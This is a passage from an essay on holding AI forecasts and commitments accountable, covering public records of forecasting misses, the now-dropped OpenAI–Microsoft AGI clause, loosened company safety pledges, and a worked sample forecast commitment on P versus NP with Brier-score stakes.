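### Keeping a record of misses

People remember having been more accurate than they were, and a public record prevents this. Keeping one takes some time each year and means publicising one's own mistakes. Cotra's review of her 2025 forecasts, in Planned Obsolescence, shows the benefit. She had believed that people usually underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. In 2025 she did the reverse, overestimating nearly every benchmark score and forecasting about $17 billion in annual revenue for three leading companies when they made $30.5 billion. For 2026 she forecast $110 billion, about 3.6 times the 2025 result, which is close to the growth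 rate she had expected the year before.

Someone else can also keep the record, but the results then depend on which forecasts and criteria they choose. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of 11 famous predictions, counting one as a hit and four as misses. The site picks "the loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't measure the accuracy of AI forecasts in general.

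Two of the ledger's verdicts can mislead. Its one hit is the olympiad gold, credited to Yudkowsky. He deserves credit for doing better than Christiano, but he gave the event a probability of only about 16%, which earns a poor Brier score of 0.71. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them. The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show how well the programs read scans.

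The ledger links to its evidence, has two AI models check its verdicts independently, and publishes its grading rules, so readers can find such problems themselves.

### When companies commit

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in advance, in a contract clause, that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from Microsoft's first investment in 2019. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and its own board would decide when it had built one.

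The clause's criterion was vague, and the party judging whether it had been met had a great deal to gain. The companies fixed the second problem in October 2025, when they agreed that independent experts would have to verify any claim of AGI (Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*). Six months later they dropped the clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, whether or not anyone builds AGI. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the new agreement offers "long-term clarity".

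Fixed dates are clearer. A little over four months later, Jensen Huang declared that OpenAI's Astra was AGI. Under the original terms, OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to agree with him, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to disagree. Nobody tested the clause, so it shows only that two parties can cancel a commitment when both prefer to, no matter how much money depends on it.

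AI developers have also promised stronger safeguards once their models reach stated levels of dangerous ability, and they have only partly kept these promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies acted before they had proof, which is a good way to handle an uncertain case. Promises to hold back have proved weaker. Since April 2025 OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Because these companies set their own thresholds, they can also rewrite them, and they have the most reason to do so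 when keeping them would be expensive.

### A sample commitment on P versus NP

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The following commitment uses invented probabilities, and the forecaster would have to add the judges' names before publishing it.

1. **Milestone.** By 31 December 2027, someone publishes a proof that P = NP, that P ≠ NP, or that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the question. An AI system must have supplied at least one idea that the proof needs.
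2. **Criteria.** Either Lean accepts the proof and it passes Kevin Buzzard's four questions, or the judges find a written proof complete. They have until 30 June 2028 to decide. A proof that relies on an unproved assumption doesn't count, nor does one that a company announces but keeps secret. The Clay Mathematics Institute's decision plays no part.
3. **Arbiter.** Three complexity theorists without financial ties to an AI company decide by majority. They and one substitute agree to serve before the forecaster publishes the terms.
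4. **Guidance.** The AI worked alone if nobody gave it a mathematical idea that the judges consider necessary to the proof. If its developer won't show them the full record, they treat the proof as guided.
5. **Hypothesis H.** By the end of 2030, the leading AI company could dismiss all its human technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra used this test for the near-full automation of AI research. Three AI researchers, chosen on the same terms as the mathematicians, will judge it in January 2031.
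6. **Revisions.** The forecaster may publish new numbers at any time, and the last set from before a solution is announced applies. Within 30 days of the judges' decision, the forecaster publishes a new probability for H and explains any difference from the table.
7. **Stake.** The forecaster gives $1,000 times their Brier score to a charity that a named critic chooses. This requires no opponent and no locked-up money.

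The forecaster starts with a 40% probability for H. The third row is a proof of a weaker result, P ≠ PSPACE, which is also an open problem and would follow from P ≠ NP.

| Outcome by the end of 2027 | If H is true | If H is false | Overall chance | H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI settles P versus NP alone | 25% | 10% | 16% | 63% |
| AI settles it with expert guidance | 15% | 10% | 12% | 50% |
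| AI proves only that P ≠ PSPACE | 12% | 10% | 11% | 44% |
| None of these | 48% | 70% | 61% | 31% |

The outcomes in the first two rows meet the milestone. Their combined probability is 40% if H is true and 20% if it is false, so the forecast is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 28%. A solution has a Bayes factor of 2, which raises the odds of H from 2:3 to 4:3, or a probability of 57%. A year without one has a Bayes factor of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which lowers the odds to 1:2, or 33%. The weighted average of the two probabilities is 0.28 × 57.1% + 0.72 × 33.3% = 40%, which equals the prior, as it should. The forecaster would give $518 after a solution and $78 otherwise.

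The forecaster may read the proof and decide that the problem needed less than they had thought. But to stay at 40% after a solution, they would have to say that the 20% should have been 40%, which would have made their forecast for the milestone 40% instead of 28%.
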